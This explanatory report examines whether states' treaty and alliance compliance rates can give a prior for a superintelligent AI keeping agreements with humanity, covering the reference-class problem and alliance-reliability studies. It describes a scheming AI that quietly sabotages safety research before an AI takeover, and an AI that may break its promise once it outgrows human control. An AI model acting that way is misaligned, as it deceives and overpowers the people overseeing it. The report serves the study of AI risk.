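# Can state treaty compliance rates predict whether a superintelligent AI would keep its agreements?

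## The question and the terms it uses

The question is whether the rate at which states keep their treaties can help anyone estimate the chance that a superintelligent AI would keep an agreement with humanity. Some writers on advanced AI expect that humans may one day make agreements with such a machine, which would be far more capable than they are. Nobody knows how likely it would be to keep them, and because it does not exist yet, it has no record to study. States do have a record, and political scientists have tried to count how often they keep and break their treaties. States also resemble the machine in at least one respect: both are powerful and answer to no higher authority.

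### Treaties, superintelligence and priors

In *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), the political scientist Beth Simmons defines a treaty as a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually in writing. She estimates that about 3,000 treaties among several states and 27,000 between two are now in effect. Treaties bind only the states that have ratified them, and no state has to ratify.

*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) uses Oran Young's definition, under which a party complies when its actual behaviour conforms to what the agreement prescribes, and violates the agreement when its behaviour departs significantly from that. Compliance does not guarantee success, since every party to a badly designed pollution treaty may do exactly what it requires and leave the air as dirty as before. A compliance rate is either the share of agreements a party kept or the share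 of occasions calling for performance on which it did what it had promised. The two can differ widely. If a government honours a trade agreement for thirty years and breaks it in the next, its compliance rate is zero counted by agreement and 30 out of 31 counted by year.

In this report, a "superintelligence" is an artificial system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a widely cited definition, given in *Hyper intelligence*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It excludes a system that beats every human at only a limited set of tasks, however hard those tasks are. A newer usage is broad enough to include any chatbot. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial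 intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their vocabulary.

A human–AI agreement is an exchange of promises between humans and an AI that has goals of its own. Without such goals, there would be nothing to negotiate. Nobody needs to bargain with a chatbot that drafts an email on request and asks for nothing extra. Whether AIs really want things is an open question, but a bargain may not depend on the answer. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the only prerequisite is that AIs "act like they're able to make deals".

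Two terms from probability remain. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in some set of past cases, and that set is the reference class. A prior is the probability someone gives an outcome before considering evidence specific to the case at hand. People often borrow the one to get the other. A lender who knows only that nine in ten borrowers of a certain kind repay will start a new applicant of that kind at 90%, then open the applicant's file and move up or down. Bayes' rule determines how far to move:

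posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence from a party that will keep its promise, divided by the probability of seeing it from a party that will break it. Suppose the compliance rate is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Evidence twice as likely to come from a breaker as from a keeper cuts the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Evidence equally likely to come from either leaves the estimate at 75%.

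A bare promise from an AI is close to that last sort of evidence. Kaarel, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, defends a bargain with a human-level AI in *Honorable AI* (2025) but concedes that AIs with no intention of keeping the deal would also agree to it. Governments can sometimes give stronger evidence. Getting a treaty through a legislature is a burden, and Simmons describes models in which only governments that mean to comply will take it on, so ratification itself is informative. Unless an AI can similarly distinguish itself from a liar, any estimate of whether it will keep its word will depend mostly on the prior, and a bad prior will go largely uncorrected.

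### A bargain with an AI that is still growing

Suppose humans have built an AI that they can still switch off. It has its own goals and no particular concern for people. The humans agree to let it grow, and they give it computing power, money and freedom to act now. In exchange, the AI promises to leave humanity a fixed share of the resources it controls once it is far stronger than humans. Later, the AI is far stronger and the share is due.

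Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe almost exactly this deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humans should not offer it. Kaarel is more hopeful and more specific. In Kaarel's version, the humans first find or make an AI of human-level ability that would keep its promises even in extreme situations. They ask it to promise to stop all other attempts to build AI of that level for 1,000 years, and then to split the universe roughly in half and leave with one of the halves. If it promises, they connect it to the outside world and let it improve itself. If it declines, it goes on living in confinement until the humans judge that it is close to being able to break out, and then they pause it. Kaarel would still prefer a very long ban on such AI.

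The two works disagree about the odds but agree about the order of events. Humans perform first, by giving up their power over the AI, and the AI performs second. By then the humans have nothing left to deliver, and the deal's whole value to them depends on whether the AI does what it promised, so it is the AI's reliability that needs estimating.

### Deals in which the AI performs while it is weak

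Much of the published work on bargaining with AIs concerns a different case, in which the AI's lead is not large enough for it to get its way against everyone else. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)*, an index page for posts on the subject, lists the lack of such a lead, called a decisive strategic advantage, among the usual assumptions.

Redwood Research's 2025 post *Making deals with early schemers* is a proposal of this kind. A schemer is an AI that has goals its developers did not intend and pursues them strategically while hiding them. It is early if it has no more than about a 1% chance of ending the period of very rapid AI progress with significant control over the future. In the post's illustrative story, set in 2028, an AI named CoCo-Q does the software engineering at a leading AI company. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages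 a little of the safety research where its work is hard to check. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which can do all of the company's AI research, and that deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover.

Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have averted this. An early scheming AI has poor alternatives to a deal, since it probably won't gain power itself and its successor may well have different goals. So humans could pay it to reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage, report security holes and give honest research advice. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had the tools to judge whether the AI had cooperated.

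In this deal the AI works first and the humans pay later, so the AI has to do more of the trusting. Redwood Research considers the humans' difficulty in making credible commitments the main bottleneck. The AI's reliability is a smaller worry, partly because humans can check much of its work and partly because it gets paid only if humans are still in charge. The post largely leaves out powerful AIs. Redwood Research expects that a powerful AI that always wants more would ignore the offer and try to take over, unless humans offered something enormous, perhaps a substantial fraction of control over the future. The bargain with the growing AI includes an offer on that scale.

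A little experimental evidence already supports deals with weak AIs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, the chance to object openly to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. Offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model fulfilled its side of the deal immediately, by objecting, and never reached a later point where it could gain by breaking its word, so the 75% figure is not a compliance rate for AIs.

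Some promises made by weak AIs still belong with the case of the growing AI, because the classification depends on how strong the AI is when it has to keep the promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a follow-up to the Redwood post, sorts what humans might get from a deal into evidence of misalignment, useful work, and a promise not to take over. Humans can verify the evidence at once, but they can probably verify the promise only in retrospect, unless the deal also gives them much tighter control over the AI. Keeping that promise requires the AI to give something up only once it is strong enough to try to seize power.

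### Why anyone would look to states

Courts enforce contracts, so figures on how often people or firms honour them reflect the courts as well as the parties. States have no such authority over them in most of their dealings. Simmons reports the dominant view among scholars of international relations that an agreement no third party can enforce has to be self-enforcing, which means that each side keeps it only as long as it gains more from continuing than from breaking off. The parties punish a breach themselves, by withdrawing future benefits or by trusting the offender less. Simmons also notes that almost all theories of credible commitment start from the same difficulty. A promise can be rational when it is made, but one or both parties are likely to face incentives to break it later. This creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one of them cannot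 be trusted to keep it, and the growing AI fits that description very closely.

Writers on AI have borrowed theory from this field. Redwood Research finds that the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states fight costly wars (private information, goods that the parties cannot divide, and commitment problems) map well onto the reasons why humans and AIs might fail to reach a deal. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson notes that constraining a powerful agent is an old problem, and analyzes superintelligence using the economics of competing jurisdictions, of rulers with a stake in everything they rule, and of trade on credit. In his model, a superintelligence that seeks to acquire things stops short of taking everything under fairly weak conditions. This result concerns restraint, which an AI could show without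 having promised anything.

Applying states' compliance rates to an AI is a bigger step than borrowing a theory, and Redwood Research does not take it. The argument for taking it would run roughly as follows. States are powerful agents with their own interests, and no higher authority enforces their promises. They still keep many of those promises, at rates that scholars have measured for particular kinds of agreement. A superintelligence would also be a powerful agent with its own interests and no higher authority over it. The rate for states is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for the AI.

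Hans Morgenthau belonged to the realist school, which explains international politics by power and interest and gives law little weight. Even so, according to Simmons, he accepted that states had scrupulously observed international law in most instances over its four hundred years. He attributed this to converging interests or to a balance of power that left states little choice. If he was right, a high compliance rate reflects states' circumstances at least as much as any general tendency of powerful agents to keep their word, and an AI in different circumstances would not necessarily comply as often.

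### Three answers and four differences

People who compare states with a superintelligent AI can reach three conclusions. The rate at which states comply with treaties may be an upper bound on the chance that the AI would keep an agreement, because states have more reason to keep their promises than a superintelligence would. It may be a lower bound, because a superintelligence would be better than any government at binding itself or at foreseeing the consequences of a breach. Or it may supply no informative prior, because the two cases have so little in common that learning that states keep 90% of their treaties rather than 50% should not change the estimate for the AI.

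Which of these is right depends mostly on four differences between a state and a superintelligence. One is repeated play, meaning that each side expects further dealings, so cheating now can hurt the cheater later. France and Germany will still be neighbours after any treaty between them lapses, but an AI that has surpassed humanity may need nothing more from it.

States and AIs also differ in internal structure. A state consists of many people, and its courts, legislature and voters can hold a government to a treaty it signed or bring in a new government that rejects the treaty. An AI might be one system or thousands of copies, and the version that owes the share may differ greatly from the version that promised it.

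Enforceability is the degree to which someone can make breaking an agreement worse for a party than keeping it. States can enforce agreements to some degree without a world government, because they can retaliate in kind or refuse to deal with the offender again. The capability gap is how much more power one party has than the other to get its way. A wide gap usually makes enforcement harder, but a small country can still hold a large one to a treaty if it has a strong enough ally. Humanity would need such an ally, or some other hold over the AI, when the time came for the AI to keep its side of the agreement.

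## The reference-class problem

Anyone who uses state compliance rates as a prior for an AI must first choose a class of past promises in which to place the AI's promise, and it fits into many. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrates this kind of difficulty. He imagines a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis and asks how likely the man is to die. One could use the death rate among men of forty or the rate among people with tuberculosis, which is different. The man belongs to both groups and to countless others.

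Aaron Roth and Alexander Williams Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace the problem back to John Venn's work of 1866 and define it exactly, adapting a definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Take a population, an outcome F that each member either has or lacks, and one member, e. The problem arises for e when there are two classes, S₁ and S₂, such that:

- e belongs to both classes;
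- neither class contains the other;
- Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂), where the bar means "given membership of".

With enough data, a statistician can measure how often F occurs in a large class, but not the probability of F for e alone, because e lives or dies only once.

### Does another theory of probability avoid it?

Frequentists define a probability as a frequency in a class, so they always need a class. Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the rival theories also face the reference-class problem, which philosophers have often considered fatal to frequentism but harmless to its rivals. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, so its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so one must choose the evidence. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome,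 and any set-up can be described in many ways. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief, but if they want those beliefs to match known frequencies, they must choose which frequencies to use.

Some accounts of probability avoid the reference-class problem, such as a subjectivism that permits any coherent set of beliefs. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. His criticism applies to people who forecast AI, since they usually mean degrees of belief when they give probabilities. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a single-case probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain it.

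Hájek separates two questions. The metaphysical one is whether the man has any single, true probability of dying, whatever class one puts him in. The epistemological one is which of the many class-relative probabilities someone should rely on. Hájek thinks the metaphysical question goes away once conditional probability is the starting point. Textbooks usually begin with unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind from them:

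P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek instead treats conditional probability, P(A | B), as basic. On this view, "the probability that he dies" is incomplete, just as "the distance to Vienna" is incomplete without a starting point. The probability that he dies given that he is forty and the probability that he dies given that he has tuberculosis can both be correct, even if they differ.

Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. The man's doctor still has to decide how aggressively to treat him, and humans considering whether to let an AI surpass them would still have to decide how much to trust it.

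### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach thought the answer was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." If a hospital has good records on forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, a doctor there should use them for a patient who fits that description. The rule makes sense because a narrower class reflects more of what the doctor knows about the patient.

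But narrow classes contain few cases, which makes their statistics unreliable. If the true compliance rate in a class is p, the rate observed in n independent cases will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 75%, that is about 2 percentage points with 400 cases and more than 12 points with a dozen. If enough details are added, the class shrinks to the case itself, whose frequency is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the outcome is known. Reichenbach's rule therefore requires the narrowing to stop while the statistics are still "reliable", but leaves that point to judgment.

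Edward Cheng, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, suggests that courts decide when to stop narrowing a reference class by using statistical methods for choosing among models. These methods typically reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity, so an extra detail is worth including only if it improves predictions enough to offset the penalty. This works only if the data include cases with and without the detail.

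The rule has a different trouble when two narrow classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a version of an old puzzle. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them paid. Ten attendees are Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him as an attendee, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule discards the 99%, because the other two classes are narrower, but it cannot choose between those two. (These particular numbers do give Alfred away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where there were only ten, so one payer was both, and that must be Alfred. If twenty people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

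According to Paul Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach believed that the only way forward in such cases was to collect data on the overlap. Thorn thinks one can often do better. If the outcome has frequency r₁ in one class and r₂ in the other, he proposes

P = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

To get this, Thorn pairs each member of one class with each member of the other, and keeps the pairs in which both members have the outcome or both lack it. P is the share of those pairs in which both have it. Suppose 60% of people in south-facing flats own cars, and 40% of people on the third floor do. If Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, the formula gives him a 50% chance of owning a car. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng, whose approach Thorn criticizes, would conclude only that the probability is between 40% and 60%. If the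 rates were 60% and 70%, Thorn's answer would be 78%, which is higher than either because he treats each class as separate evidence of car ownership.

### The growing AI's promise in four classes

An AI's promise to give humanity a share of its future resources belongs to at least four reference classes: promises by great powers, if that term covers any agent strong enough to do largely as it likes; promises to parties that will be unable to retaliate; promises made before a large shift in power; and promises by trained machines.

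None of the first three classes contains another. Great powers make promises to their equals, small states make promises to people who cannot retaliate, and either kind of promise can come before a shift in power or during a long period of stability. So Reichenbach's rule does not determine which class to use, just as it did not with Alfred.

Some invented figures show how much the way of combining classes can matter. Say that great powers keep 80% of their promises, and that parties of all kinds keep 30% of their promises to those who cannot retaliate. Thorn's formula gives 63% for a promise in both classes. Kyburg and Teng's approach gives a range from 30% to 80%. The philosopher John Pollock had a third method, which also uses the frequency in a background population. It amounts to this:

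odds = (odds in class 1 × odds in class 2) / odds in the background

If parties in general keep 80% of their promises, learning that this promise comes from a great power adds no information, and Pollock's formula gives 30%. Thorn's formula gives the same answers as Pollock's when the background frequency is 50%.

Thorn objects that Pollock's background population is the set of all objects, which leads to some peculiar results. Using promises as the background would avoid that, but treaties, business contracts and promises between friends would all give different background rates, so the reference-class problem would recur in choosing the background. Thorn also grants that the rates in two classes place no limit on the rate where the classes overlap, unless one of those rates is 0 or 1. For example, great powers could keep 80% of their promises overall and nearly none of those they make to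 the helpless.

The fourth class is harder still to combine with the others. No trained machine has ever been a party to a treaty, so the class of promises by trained machines has no recorded overlap with any class of treaties. The statistics on great powers are really statistics on powerful states. To include the AI, one has to widen the class to powerful agents in general, and then every member with a treaty record is a human institution. Cheng's approach could use treaty data to test whether the other side's weakness affects compliance. It could not use them to test whether being a machine does. (Some critics go further and deny that any reference class exists for such an AI.)

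### The case for starting from base rates

Despite these difficulties, people who ignore base rates tend to forecast badly. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In their terms, a forecaster takes the inside view by predicting from the plans and details of the case at hand, and the outside view by setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

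Their best-known example is one of Kahneman's own projects. As Kahneman and Lovallo tell it, he was helping to develop a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel in 1976. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone on the team to write down how many months the work would take. A colleague then tried to recall how other teams at a similar stage had fared. About 40% of those teams had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The colleague also said that their own team was, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. The colleague already knew about the other teams when everyone wrote down their estimates.

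Humans negotiating with an AI could make the same error. After studying this one AI for months, they would have a detailed story about why it was trustworthy. A record of how similar promises turned out would be a useful check on that story, if someone could identify which promises were similar.

### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), accepts the evidence for the outside view in planning but doubts that it extends to questions about advanced AI. He cites an experiment in which people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. The outside view works here because the new case is as similar to the earlier cases as they are to each other, and roughly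 the same forces produced them all.

Yudkowsky thinks AI is different because each side can choose a class that suits it. One participant in the debate had grouped belief in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and alleged that such beliefs had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with four earlier transitions to faster growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that forecasts of business as usual will look far too conservative. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis". People will be able to tell which class was right only after the event, too late to use it for a forecast.

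People can also pick treaties to suit their conclusion. An optimist can choose trade agreements between neighbours, and a pessimist can choose promises to peoples who had no army. Yudkowsky's barrel analogy can also be applied to treaties as a whole. Treaties cover subjects as different as fishing quotas and nuclear warheads, so an AI's promise to share resources would not stand out for its subject alone. But treaties hardly vary in who makes the promise, and the AI differs from every state far more than states differ from each other.

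Hanson rejects such a strict standard. In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had said that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single source. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that looser comparisons can still be useful. One could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, count how often those events happened, and then include other characteristics of the predictions in a regression. Yudkowsky answered that if a reference class is not immediately obvious, a forecaster cannot make one up and call the result an outside view. Commenting on the 2010 post, Hanson also denied having tried to end the discussion. He regards the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum and thinks what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

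Hanson is right that imperfect comparisons can carry information. But as a comment on *Outside View as the Main Debiasing Technique* points out, people need inside-view models, some theory of the subject, to sort things into classes at all. Someone who puts an AI in the same class as great powers must already believe that power matters more to promise-keeping than, say, having voters.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, would drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view". He finds that people now use "outside view" to cover deference to experts, extrapolation of trends and even a general suspicion of strange ideas, so these methods gain credibility from research on something narrower. He recommends naming the method used, and he reserves "analogy" for comparisons with small samples or weaker similarities. By that standard, applying treaty compliance rates to an AI is closer to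 analogy, however many treaties are counted. One reply to Kokotajlo is that participants in forecasting tournaments also have many reference classes to choose from, and the best of them still make good predictions. That is fair evidence that people can choose classes sensibly for ordinary political questions, where they soon find out whether they were right.

### An attempt to use many classes at once

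Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, answers the complaint about reference-class tennis by collecting many classes and comparing what they imply. He considers the chance that AI with superhuman general ability causes human extinction or takes control of resources, and none of his classes concerns promises. Still, his exercise shows how much an estimate can change when someone combines classes carefully and openly.

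The table below shows the prior for extinction within fifty years from each of his reference classes. The last row is their average, weighted toward the classes he finds more informative.

| Reference class | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
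| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| All classes together | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. Freitas-Groff uses the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.01% is about 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1%.

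The choice of class can matter as much as the choice of average, even within a single row. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, went extinct shortly after humans arrived. That gives 50% if the class contains only humans. But other great apes are also intelligent, and to Freitas-Groff's knowledge they have driven no species to extinction. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape lowers the figure to about 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to about 0.1%.

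Freitas-Groff's prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. His prior for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%. He calls the work rough and expects readers to adjust the results, but he thinks the spread is informative because it shows which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his data, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

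A similar exercise for promises could show how much an optimist's estimate depended on, for example, treaties between equals, but not whether the optimist was right to rely on them.

### Why more data would not settle it

Roth and Tolbert show that large data sets can settle disagreements of this kind when someone has many predictions to make, as insurers and hospitals do. Two statistical models may fit the known facts about every reference class checked so far and still often disagree about individual patients. The patients on whom they disagree by more than some margin ε can be split into two new groups, according to which model gives the higher probability. In the larger group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must miss the actual average outcome by more than ε/2.

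The statistician corrects that model, which lowers its squared error, and repeats the procedure. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop, and by then the two models give similar predictions for almost everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that around 34,000 data points would bring two models that start out reasonably accurate within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

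Simmons's estimate of some 30,000 treaties in effect is about that size. If someone recorded whether the parties had kept each one, two scholars with rival models of compliance might be able to resolve most of their disagreements about treaties. Roth and Tolbert stress that the method cannot resolve a disagreement about a single prediction. It also needs outcomes from the cases on which the models disagree. Two models could make nearly the same predictions for almost every treaty and still give the AI's promise a 90% and a 10% chance of being kept, and the treaty data could not show which was wrong. Choosing between them would require knowing why states keep their treaties and whether the same reasons would move the AI.

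## What the interstate compliance rates measure

*Previous commitments & future promises*, a paper on the credibility of states' commitments, notes that most research on whether states keep them has looked at military alliances. Compliance with alliances is easy to count because the promises are in writing and a war soon shows which states fought for their allies. Yet the published rates range from 14% to 75%, so anyone who wants to use one to predict an AI's behavior needs to know why they differ.

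### From 25% to 75% and back down

Storm's 2023 review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Measuring alliance reliability*, traces these compliance rates back to two studies from 1980. Alan Sabrosky, covering 1816 to 1965, found that states joined their allies' wars 27% of the time. Randolph Siverson and Joel King found a rate of 23%. The unit in this research is the "alliance performance opportunity", an occasion on which a war tests an alliance. A war that triggers three alliances counts as three opportunities.

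In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) found such low rates hard to reconcile with theories of why leaders form alliances, and they reexamined what the treaties required. Many apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, bound the United States to help only against communist aggression, so the United States had no duty under that treaty to intervene when India attacked Pakistan, a fellow member, in 1971.

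Leeds and colleagues therefore counted only the occasions on which a treaty's terms called for action, and they left out treaties that promised only consultation. A state honoured its commitment if it fought beside its partner or stayed neutral, as it had promised. It violated the commitment if it fought against its partner or failed to give promised military help. By these rules, states honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

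Both results can be right. A state that promised neutrality and stayed out of the war counted as a failure in the 1980 test but counts as keeping its promise in the later one. The 1980 figures estimate how often partners fight alongside a country at war. The later figure is the relevant one for an AI because it estimates how often partners do what they promised.

In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied similar rules to a longer period, 1816 to 2003, and found a lower rate of 50%. For defence alliances alone it was 41%, with commitments honoured in 42 of 102 tests. Storm counts 59 of those tests before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onwards. States honoured their commitments in only six of the later tests, or 14%, so they must have done so in 36 of the earlier ones, or 61%. An unpublished paper that Storm mentions gives a similar overall rate, 52% for 1816 to 1991.

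The most recent estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), is higher. Using new data and several coding rules, they conclude that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

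| Study | Period | What it counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whether allies did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, for all kinds of alliance | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | The same, for defence alliances | 61% |
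| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | The same, for defence alliances | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | The same, with updated data | About 67% |

The 43 later cases on Storm's list come from only twenty wars, so many of them are closely related. The Sinai war of 1956 accounts for four violations and the Six-Day War of 1967 for five. The Arab League's treaty appears seven times, always as a violation. The sampling error on the 14% compliance rate would be about 5 percentage points if the cases were independent, and about 8 if each war counted as one case. Neither is large enough to explain the drop from 61%, but the drop may reflect how a few overlapping groups of states behaved more than any general decline in how often states keep their promises.

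### One default among ten allies

If ten states promise to defend an eleventh and nine of them do, reliability is 90% when each ally is counted separately, but 0% when an alliance counts as kept only if every member keeps it. Chiba and colleagues publish estimates of both kinds.

This choice can change how real cases are classified. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count the treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War. Storm notes that a later version of the war data includes New Zealand among the participants, so the treaty would count as honoured. That correction alone would raise the compliance rate after 1945 from 14% to 16%.

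If an alliance counts as honored only when every ally fulfills its commitment, larger alliances will have lower compliance rates even if their members are just as reliable. If each ally has an independent 90% chance of fulfilling its commitment, an alliance with one ally to call on will be honored 90% of the time, and one with ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This may explain some of the poor record of multilateral alliances.

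If the growing AI counts as a single party, the compliance rates for individual allies fit it better. But its promise has no end date, and each added year lowers the chance that the promise is never broken, just as each added member lowers the chance that every ally complies. An AI with a 99% chance of keeping its promise in any given year, independently of other years, would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. An alliance is tested in one war, so the alliance rates are closer to the chance that an AI keeps its promise once than to the chance that it keeps it permanently.

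### Help that falls short of war

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as taking part in a war if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. They count an ally that meets neither threshold as having violated its defence treaty. Storm argues that this rule misses much of the real help allies give, and uses the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis as the main example.

In August 1958, the People's Republic of China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands that Taiwan held just off the mainland, cutting off their supplies. The United States, which had a defence treaty with Taiwan, sent howitzers, equipped Taiwanese fighter jets with Sidewinder missiles and escorted supply boats. In October, China declared a ceasefire on condition that the escorts stop. The data list this as an American violation. The treaty required each party only to "act to meet the common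 danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Storm concludes that the treaty committed the United States to some kind of defence, possibly including force, but that nobody can say exactly how much.

Honduras and El Salvador fought the Football War in 1969. The United States had promised to defend both countries under two multilateral treaties. Both treaties count as violated, even though the United States could not have fought for either country without fighting an ally.

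The data also count the United States as breaking its promise to Taiwan in an earlier crisis in 1954–55 and, in 1971, a separate agreement to help Pakistan. These five entries are the whole American record from 1945 to 2003 after Storm removed the cases in which the United States owed no help, so its compliance rate is 0%. Over the same period it had 19 defence alliances covering 71 states, and at one point it kept 193,000 soldiers in Europe. NATO has activated its mutual-defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state.

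Storm would prefer to measure degrees of reliability. Such a measure would also fit the case of the growing AI. If the AI promised humanity half of its resources and handed over a tenth, it would break its word, but that tenth might still be far more than humanity has ever owned. A measure that recorded only whether the promise was kept or broken would put that outcome in the same category as extinction.

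### Which promises states break

States break about a quarter of their alliance commitments on the stricter reading of the treaties. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) examines what distinguishes these violations, using detailed data on commitments from 1816 to 1944. According to formal models, alliances are burdensome to form, so leaders should mostly form the ones they expect to honour. Leeds reasons that when a state violates an alliance, either something has changed since its leaders signed or the state suffers less than others do for breaking its word.

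The data support both. States were more likely to violate a treaty if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they joined the alliance. Leeds calls these changes powerful predictors. A state that has grown stronger may no longer need its partner, one that has grown weaker may be too weak to fight the war, and a new regime may not feel bound by its predecessor's promises. Major powers and non-democratic states also broke their commitments more often, and Leeds argues that both suffer less when they do.

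The growing AI would match at least two of these descriptions. The bargain is meant to let the AI gain power between making its promise and having to keep it, and by the end it would be stronger than any major power in history. It would presumably also have no voters. Someone who starts from the 75% average should therefore lower their estimate even before considering anything specific to AI.

It is much harder to say how far down. Some states in Leeds's data gained or lost power relative to others, sometimes quickly, but none became far more powerful than all the rest. A statistical model fitted to those changes can't be used to reliably predict the effect of an increase in power thousands of times larger. The evidence on major powers is also old. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found few major powers among the alliances that wars had tested, and that they suspect nuclear weapons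 have discouraged attacks on the strongest states and their allies.

### States choose treaties they can keep

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international regulation argued that states generally obey their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most lapses on vague wording, a lack of means, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this group the managerial school. They accept its finding that compliance is high but reject the optimistic conclusions it draws from that.

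In their analogy, a school-board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States similarly choose their treaties from a vast number of possibilities, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect someone to violate constantly.

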